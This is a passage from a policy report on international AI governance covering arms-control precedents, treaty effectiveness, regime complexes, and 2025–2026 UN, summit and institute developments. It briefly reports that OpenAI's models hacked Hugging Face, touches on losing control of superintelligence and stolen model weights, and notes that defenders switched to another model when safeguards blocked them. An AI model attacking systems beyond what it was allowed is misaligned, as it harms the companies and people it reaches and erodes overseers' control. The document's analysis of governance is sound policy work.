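The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's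 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

Several years of talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating but might learn secrets from American drug companies and biological defence programmes. Countries still find it hard to agree on new obligations. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the Convention already provides a legal basis for making DNA suppliers screen their orders, but that countries would probably struggle to reach consensus on saying so.

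### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. It built on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to cooperate but required no cuts, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains. Only 24 countries negotiated the Protocol, but every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

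Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success with CFCs to money. The companies that made CFCs could profit from selling the substitutes, so the Protocol was a "best-case scenario" for them. The same treaty worked more slowly on methyl bromide, a pesticide that many farmers found hard to replace. The institutions were the same in both cases, so they don't by themselves explain the difference in speed.

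Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and trade, which invites cheating, and smugglers sold CFCs in the United States for years. But the members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and paid poorer members to switch. Scientists can also check compliance independently by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

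### Why arms control is rare

States seldom limit their weapons, apparently because they fear that rivals will cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could dispel its rivals' fear by letting inspectors in, and they built a model to explain why it often refuses.

One state might secretly arm, and a rival watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost, k, for a chance, λ, of acquiring a new weapon. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. The next period counts for δ times as much as the present one, where δ is below 1. An agreement saves the two states a total of S by avoiding an arms race or a war, so S is also the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. T is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if the agreement collapsed without it. An agreement without inspections is possible if:

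δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλT − k

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the rival detects a failed attempt. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states can agree without inspections. If not, inspectors can raise τ. In the model, some level of inspection would always be enough if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming. In practice, they also learn where its bases are and what it lacks, which makes it a more attractive target. A state will refuse inspections if its rival would gain more by using that information than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

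Some illustrative numbers show how speed makes the problem worse. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states together, and that a conflict would leave the rival with 5 and the other state with 3. S is then 2. If the new weapon would be worth 8 to the state that built it, T is 5. With k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the model's formulas give these limits:

| Chance per period that secret arming succeeds | Detection needed without inspections | Highest value of conflict to the rival that an agreement with inspections can survive |
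|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 6.1 |
| 40% | 91% | 5.1 |

If arming is twice as fast, the rival must be about three times as likely to detect it. Inspectors must also reveal almost nothing of military use, because conflict is already worth 5 to the rival without inspections.

The theory fits the period between the world wars well. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning its low stocks of war material.

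Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear for his life. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is probably too confident, since the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

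The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Whether treaties work in general

In a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties in six fields and combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

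Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was linked to better results in those five fields. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Treaties negotiated by more countries also seemed to have less effect. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it to improve their image and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

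Trade agreements are easier to enforce because countries can withdraw the benefits they exchange. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where one government loses little if another breaks its promise. Disarmament is closer to trade, because a state can resume arming if its rival cheats. Detecting a violation helps only if somebody will respond to it, which may explain why transparency made no difference in the 2022 review but is so important to Coe and Vaynman.

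The review gives reason to doubt that a large AI treaty would work if it depended on goodwill. It is weaker evidence about a deal between the United States and China, because it covered only treaties among more than two countries and so left out SALT I and the INF Treaty. Averages can also obscure successes such as the Montreal Protocol. And governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to other treaties would achieve less than the review suggests.

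### How AI compares

The scholars in Hatz's review mostly accept that AI resembles nuclear technology in its military importance, its mixture of civilian and military uses, and the scale of harm it could cause. They tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, though not of military AI, and many doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA. Hatz concludes that the analogy is still useful because even understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. But Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so the review probably makes the analogy look more popular than it is.

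AI is harder to limit than missiles because it has so many uses. Interwar aviation is a closer precedent. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. Governments face a similar choice with AI. A broad limit on capability would make violations harder to disguise but would sacrifice more medical and economic benefits, while a ban on military uses alone would preserve more of those benefits but be much harder to check.

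Private development seems a smaller obstacle to restraining AI than it looks, although many scholars see it as another difference from nuclear technology, which governments controlled from the start. Private companies also made CFCs, and governments regulated those companies through national law. Civilian sites may be easier to open to inspectors because they hold fewer military secrets, although this advantage will shrink as AI companies do more defence work. The companies' incentives are a bigger problem, because CFC makers could sell a substitute, but an AI company that paused would have only its existing models to sell while competitors outside the agreement caught up.

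Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its dependence on scarce physical inputs. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain and developers use them in large data centres, so several proposals treat them as the equivalent of bomb material. One of the more optimistic works in the review argues that checking compliance with AI agreements could become no harder than with nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare early. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and better training methods could make them less of a bottleneck, as new deposits did for uranium. Better sensors will not necessarily help, since *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology for checking an agreement can also make espionage more effective.

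A thief can copy an AI model's weights in full and run them anywhere with enough chips. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, but biological weapons are closer, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock and a laboratory is easy to disguise. The Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban is therefore a serious warning for any AI agreement without inspections. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project is in Hatz's review, argues from the example of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos that even with security as strict as it was there, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. This is a further reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead on safety work.

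Losing control of a superintelligence would also harm the country that built it, just as ozone depletion harmed the countries that caused it. In this respect, the prospects for agreement are better than in 1946, when the United States had no reason to fear its own bombs and the Soviet Union could hope to catch up. But governments in the 1940s had seen Hiroshima, and those that negotiated the Montreal Protocol had measurements of the ozone hole. Governments today have no comparable evidence that superintelligence would escape control. Chemical companies also couldn't claim that their own CFCs would spare the ozone layer, whereas an AI developer can believe that its own system will be the safe one.

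## Should AI be governed by one world body or by many linked ones?

Many linked bodies can deal with most of the problems AI causes, but they can restrain a race only if the countries with leading developers accept some of the same limits. A single world authority could in principle set those limits for everyone, but it would be slow to create, hard to reform if badly designed, and unlikely to attract the countries whose membership would matter most.

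### What a governance ecosystem looks like

The Beijing AI Principles call for an "AI governance ecosystem" without describing how it would work. The nearest scholarly term is a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no hierarchy among them. For example, the International Organization for Standardization, the engineers' association IEEE and the UN's telecommunication agency all work on technical standards for AI, and none can overrule the others.

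Polycentric governance is a similar idea, in which many decision-making bodies deal with a shared problem. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how people manage water and fisheries, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies to AI. The term "regime complex" only describes an arrangement, but people who write about polycentric governance usually think it can work well. Different places can try different rules and learn from each other, and if one body fails, others can take over. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls this "resilience through redundancy".

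The alternative is to put a whole issue under one umbrella body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat the choice as a spectrum. Trade is near the centralised end because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it. Environmental policy, with its hundreds of separate treaties, is near the other end.

AI governance resembles environmental governance, which is spread across many institutions, more than trade governance, which centres on the World Trade Organization. A 2025 survey of more than a hundred AI governance institutions by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. The variety of rules is growing too. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) discusses a report that sorts the rules into layers, from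 broad principles to detailed tools, and counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020. Yet *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states had joined none of the seven most important initiatives and only seven had joined all of them.

The institutions may also be separating into two groups. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 institutions and agreements by subtracting the weight each gives to rights and safety from the weight it gives to sovereignty, development and openness. The European Union's AI Act scored −2, the UN's new AI bodies 0, and China's proposed organisation +2. Western-led bodies mostly admit countries that share their values, whereas the Chinese proposal was open to any state.

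Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership with a focus on development. Their scores make this less clear, since UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to every country and scored +1. They also scored the Chinese organisation on its stated plans, before governments signed its founding agreement. But the division seems real. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) had already seen signs of "two separate AI governance ecosystems", because China was not in the Global Partnership on AI and no Chinese company was in the industry-led Partnership on AI.

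Chinese researchers have also complained about fragmentation. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which 15 Chinese institutions launched together, describes governance as the joint work of governments, companies, international organisations and charities. This is very close to the Beijing ecosystem, but the report says existing mechanisms "remain highly fragmented" and partly blames countries that build "exclusive blocs".

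### Four institutions to copy

Proposals for new AI institutions usually start from an existing one. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts these proposals into seven models. Four existing institutions come up most often, and each would contribute a different function.

A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would contribute inspection. OpenAI's leaders proposed one for superintelligence in 2023. Its inspectors might look for large data centres and check what developers do in them. Roberts and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because AI has no clear boundaries as a policy area and the agency would need unprecedented access to private companies. That is a good argument against an agency for all AI, but a weaker one against an agency that inspects only the largest training projects. A more serious difficulty is that inspectors need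 an agreed limit to check. The IAEA gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, eleven years after its founding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes both an agency and a treaty.

A panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would contribute scientific assessment. One of the IPCC's recent reports had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. An AI panel could help rivals agree on how dangerous AI is, which matters because a mutual pause is stable only if both sides think the danger is high enough. But research on the risks of frontier AI is much thinner than climate science, and it goes out of date faster. Governments also nominate the IPCC's experts and approve its summaries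 line by line. This gives the summaries authority, but on AI it would invite political pressure.

A laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would contribute joint research. Ho and colleagues imagine leading researchers there sharing computing power and working on AI safety. The researchers would need access to the companies' best models, which a participant might copy, and the laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. It would also do little to change the race unless it replaced some of the competing projects.

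The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would contribute a model for common standards with a penalty for ignoring them. It checks how well countries regulate aviation, and other countries can close their airspace to flights from those that fall short. Governments could similarly refuse AI products from countries with poor safety rules, or refuse to sell those countries chips. This might work for subscription AI services, but it would work less well for open-weight models.

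No single organisation has to do all of this, and a good reason to keep the science separate is that a scientific body that also negotiated limits would be under pressure to adjust its findings to suit the negotiations. The proposals come partly from industry, since several of Ho's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which the new bodies would help to govern.

### Arguments for each design

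One body would have more authority than many linked ones. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body could also prevent institutions from working against each other. For example, from 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues blame the long delay in correcting this on the lack of a body with authority over both ozone depletion and climate change.

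A single world body would also be cheaper, because each separate body needs its own staff and AI experts are expensive. Poor countries and charities can't send people to every meeting. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants similarly complained that overlapping rules take small organisations the most effort to reconcile.

One argument against a single world body is that large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. These figures are better evidence about the effect of the number of countries than about centralisation, because both negotiations belonged to the same trade system. But a world authority for AI would need many members, and the technology changes a great deal in 91 months.

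A central body is also a single point of failure. If it collapsed, governments might be reluctant to try again, and if it survived but did little, it could block something better. Lobbyists would also have only one body to influence. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many bodies only partly protects against this, since the richest companies can afford to lobby all of them.

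Concerns about participation can support either approach. Following many small bodies takes a lot of resources, but a country can join only those it likes. A single body has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

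The main danger of having many bodies is forum shopping, in which a country or company takes an issue to whichever forum suits it best, often the most lenient one. Doing this well takes power, and rich countries have done it most successfully. They moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping does more harm than good, because campaigners can use it too. When talks on landmines stalled, supporters of a ban left and negotiated their own treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A landmine ban can still save many lives without them, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. Forum shopping is therefore a greater danger in an AI race, where a leading developer could use a single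 lenient forum to avoid stricter rules. A central body does not guarantee strict rules either, since its members may agree only on what the least willing member will accept.

Roberts and colleagues favour many bodies. They argue that cooperation is hard because states compete over AI and cannot be sure others will keep their promises, and because international institutions already overlap and adapt badly. A new authority would not solve the first problem and might worsen the second. They would rather give existing institutions common goals, a trusted source of expertise and ways to settle conflicts. Their model is climate policy, which relied less on a central bargain after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009 and more on action by cities, companies and individual countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is even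 more pessimistic about a global framework.

This is probably right about what governments will accept. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed the matter at a summit in 2024, there was no appetite for an ambitious new institution and no money for one. But climate policy is a discouraging model for governing a fast-moving technology, because progress is still difficult after decades of work, despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

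*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of a regime complex suits commercial AI, where institutions share a problem, but not the strategic rivalry over artificial general intelligence, where states have incompatible aims. This overstates the conflict, since no state wants to lose control of its own system. Still, a committee on biased hiring software does nothing to reassure a rival's defence ministry. Cihon and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical".

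### An incident that crosses a border

Suppose a company in country A discovers that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. Two weeks later, criminals use the copy to attack hospital computers in country B, and patients die. For this case, the table compares a single world agency with two versions of a system of linked bodies.

| Question | One world agency | Many separate bodies | Many bodies with shared rules |
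|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the theft? | The agency at once, then every member | A's regulator, perhaps only after the deaths | A's regulator at once, then its counterpart in B |
| Who investigates? | The agency, with access to the company | B's police, if A agrees to help | A and B together, by an agreed procedure |
| Who can act? | The agency, if A has accepted its orders | A, B and the companies, each alone | A, B and the companies, with coordinated fixes |

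The two weeks before the attack matter most, because B could use them to protect its hospitals. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law on frontier AI counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. In nearly all cases, the EU's AI Act also treats an event as a serious incident only after harm has occurred. But the company cannot see what happens in B's hospitals, and the hospitals do not know that anyone has stolen a model. The company could still warn people voluntarily, with some damage to its reputation.

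Public health has a better rule, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox to the WHO, whether or not it has spread. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to stolen model weights, AI help in making weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They tested their criteria on ten incidents and variations of them, and judged that five needed international coordination and two needed an alert. They discarded the other three, including one that involved military targeting, which existing rules exclude. That exclusion would be a serious gap in an AI race, because governments have the most reason to hide military accidents.

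Aviation offers a precedent for the investigation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer take part. The aim is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. An AI inquiry would also have to find out which model the attackers used and who had modified it. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends common incident categories, compatible records and reliable ways to identify models, none of which requires countries to have the same laws.

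Neither design does much to stop the attackers. The company can close a customer's account, but it cannot switch off a stolen copy. A cloud provider could, if it knew the copy was running on its machines. An agency could order the provider to do so, but only if the provider's government had accepted that power in advance. The IAEA has no such power over a country that defies it. It can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any response.

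A central agency would therefore be clearly better than today's separate bodies at spreading the warning and investigating, but only slightly better than separate bodies that shared a reporting rule.

### What the Beijing call would need

The Beijing AI Principles call for an ecosystem that shares experience and prevents a malicious race. Many different members help with the first aim because they have more experience to share. Preventing a race is harder. The fisheries and irrigation systems that Ostrom found had lasted for generations had many centres of decision, but they also survived partly because their users agreed on who could take how much, watched one another and punished cheats, lightly at first. The Beijing text includes the many centres but no limits, monitoring or penalties.

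A limit on AI capability would not need every country's agreement at first. Few places can build frontier AI, so Roberts and colleagues think an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, although the three want different kinds of rules. Cihon and colleagues mention that several narrow treaties could replace one comprehensive package, so that a major power could accept some of them without accepting all. A duty to report stolen model weights would be a sensible first treaty, because a government would give up much less than under a limit on capability. To discourage forum shopping, members could deny chips or market access to countries that don't join.

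The rules would also have to bind companies. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their technology laws consistent with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. Chesterman sees this as a basic weakness, because a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Governments can still compel companies through national law, so an agreement between states could work if each state enforced it at home.

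Chesterman also argues that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. If so, governments may not agree to report stolen models until something like the attack on B's hospitals has happened.

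## What have the United Nations, summits and new organisations achieved?

The United Nations, the AI summits and several new organisations have given governments shared scientific evidence, regular meetings and many voluntary promises. By December 2026, none had set a limit on frontier AI that a leading developer had to obey. Texts signed by both the United States and China are usually general, and at least one of the two countries usually hasn't signed the texts with more specific safety commitments.

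| Body or text | Who belongs | What it may do | Main results | Binding? | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Assess evidence | Preliminary report | No | Experts from both |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss | Co-chairs' summary | No | Both |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Pass resolutions that bind all UN members | Debates on AI | Not so far | Both, with vetoes |
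| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments and companies the host invites | Issue joint statements | Declarations, company commitments, a scientific report | No | Both attend, but each has declined to sign a text |
| Network of state AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Test models together | Joint tests | No | United States only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states | Train people, share technology, set up working groups | Founding agreement | A treaty, but without limits on AI development | China only |
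| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Coordinate testing and warnings | Joint declaration | No | Neither |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 a single UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it.

The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although the list included two American and two Chinese scientists.

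The UN (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects a comprehensive one in 2027. Two of the findings highlighted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) bear directly on an AI race. One is that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The other is that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so an agreement between them would cover most of that computing power.

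The Panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The Panel makes no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs thought these would politicise the evidence. That was probably the right choice, because a government that rejects global rules can accept a finding more easily than a recommendation. Its annual schedule is a bigger weakness. At the growth rate the Panel reports, the capacity of AI agents would grow between three and eight times between reports. The Panel will publish shorter briefs in between, but the planned ones cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, not loss of control.

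The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that does not bind any government. Its main themes include closing the gap between rich and poor countries, protecting human rights and children, and increasing cooperation.

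In the more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This makes it harder to use the UN to prevent an AI race. Most of its members have no frontier developer to restrain, so they reasonably ask for access to AI before limits on it. In the Dialogue, they far outnumber the members that have one.

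The United States and China used the meeting to promote their own policies. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and Chinese officials presented their cheap open-source models as a public good, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States took part only at working level, and an adviser from the White House science office gave a speech.

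In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some experts thought the Geneva talks were the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found them too abstract. The Dialogue may not have long to improve, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Panel's mandate lasts three years.

### The Security Council and the one-year deadline

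The Security Council could do much more than the Dialogue, because its binding resolutions apply to every UN member. But each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution, so the Council could restrain an AI race between the two countries only if both agreed.

On 23 September 2026 the Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Bengio spoke, along with the heads of three American AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for secure channels through which governments and technical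 experts could warn each other, and Amodei wanted countries to notify one another of incidents that affect global security.

Because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, Delangue wanted companies to be required to share complete records of what their AI agents do. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-source Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

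The speakers agreed less about who should have the technology. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding common tests and ways for states to check that others keep their promises. Delangue thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, and called for more open-source tools. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily comply with the kind of testing regime that Altman and Amodei want. That is a fair concern, but wider access to the most capable open-weight models would make the ban Amodei proposed harder to enforce.

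Altman also told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race that would prevent it from slowing down, and that it had done so alone before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace at the frontier. These releases don't prove that either company has abandoned caution, but rivals will probably pay more attention to them than to speeches.

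Two months later, governments had still not started on common rules. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that he wanted common minimum requirements for frontier AI, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a way to hold companies to account. He also said that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving "an uncontrolled race".

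A secretary-general cannot make governments negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. The deadline would be hard to meet even with willing governments, who took two years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol.

### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

The AI summits began outside the UN, when Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Other countries then held their own.

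| Summit | Government text | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | United States and Britain |
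| Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No major AI power |

The Bletchley signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported what became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Over 100 experts worked on the second edition, and more than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). China backed that edition, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

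At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety policies. Each would define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These promises may be the most useful thing the summits have produced, because they apply to the companies that build frontier AI and include a condition for stopping. But each company chooses its own limit and can change it later, and the Future of Life Institute has since found that the largest developers have weakened key commitments.

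The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. A stronger text might have satisfied Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

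Both countries signed in Delhi, where the declaration relied on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still support the declaration because it gave nobody authority over the United States. The name of the summits had meanwhile changed from "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and "AI Impact Summit" in 2026, and more governments signed as danger became less central to the agenda.

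### The network of state AI institutes

After the Bletchley Park summit, several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. China later set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but did not join the network.

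In their first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts examined Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, for general knowledge, false answers and ability in several languages. A second exercise compared models' safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, focusing more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores.

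A limit on AI capability would depend on this modest work, because two governments cannot agree on how dangerous a model is allowed to be if their laboratories measure danger differently. But the network cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model, so access depends on voluntary agreements, such as those the American institute made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

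In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its institute, and the United States had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name may have helped to keep the Americans, who consider its technical work useful, in the group. China's absence is a more serious problem, because Beijing has little reason to trust tests that its rivals designed without it.

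### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest contribution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference there in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories.

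Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam soon followed, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). With Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania, they brought the membership to 37. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, lists the members. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that these countries have nearly half the world's land and people.

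By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had ratified the agreement. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing, quotes a spokesman as saying that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organisation running. Four months after Xi announced that WAICO had been established, it was still barely operating.

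The founding agreement provides for a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state can join. WAICO has three priorities:

- building AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges between governments
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and building open-source projects together
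- supporting the UN's own work on AI and development

The agreement also mentions safe and trustworthy AI, but none of these priorities involves limiting frontier development or inspecting anyone.

No member of the European Union has joined the Council, and neither have the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier. So even if the Council adopted strict safety rules, the only leading companies they could restrain would be Chinese ones, which Beijing can already regulate.

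Supporters see WAICO as a way to share technology that poorer countries would otherwise struggle to get. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had already made progress with training in Southeast Asia and presented itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race".

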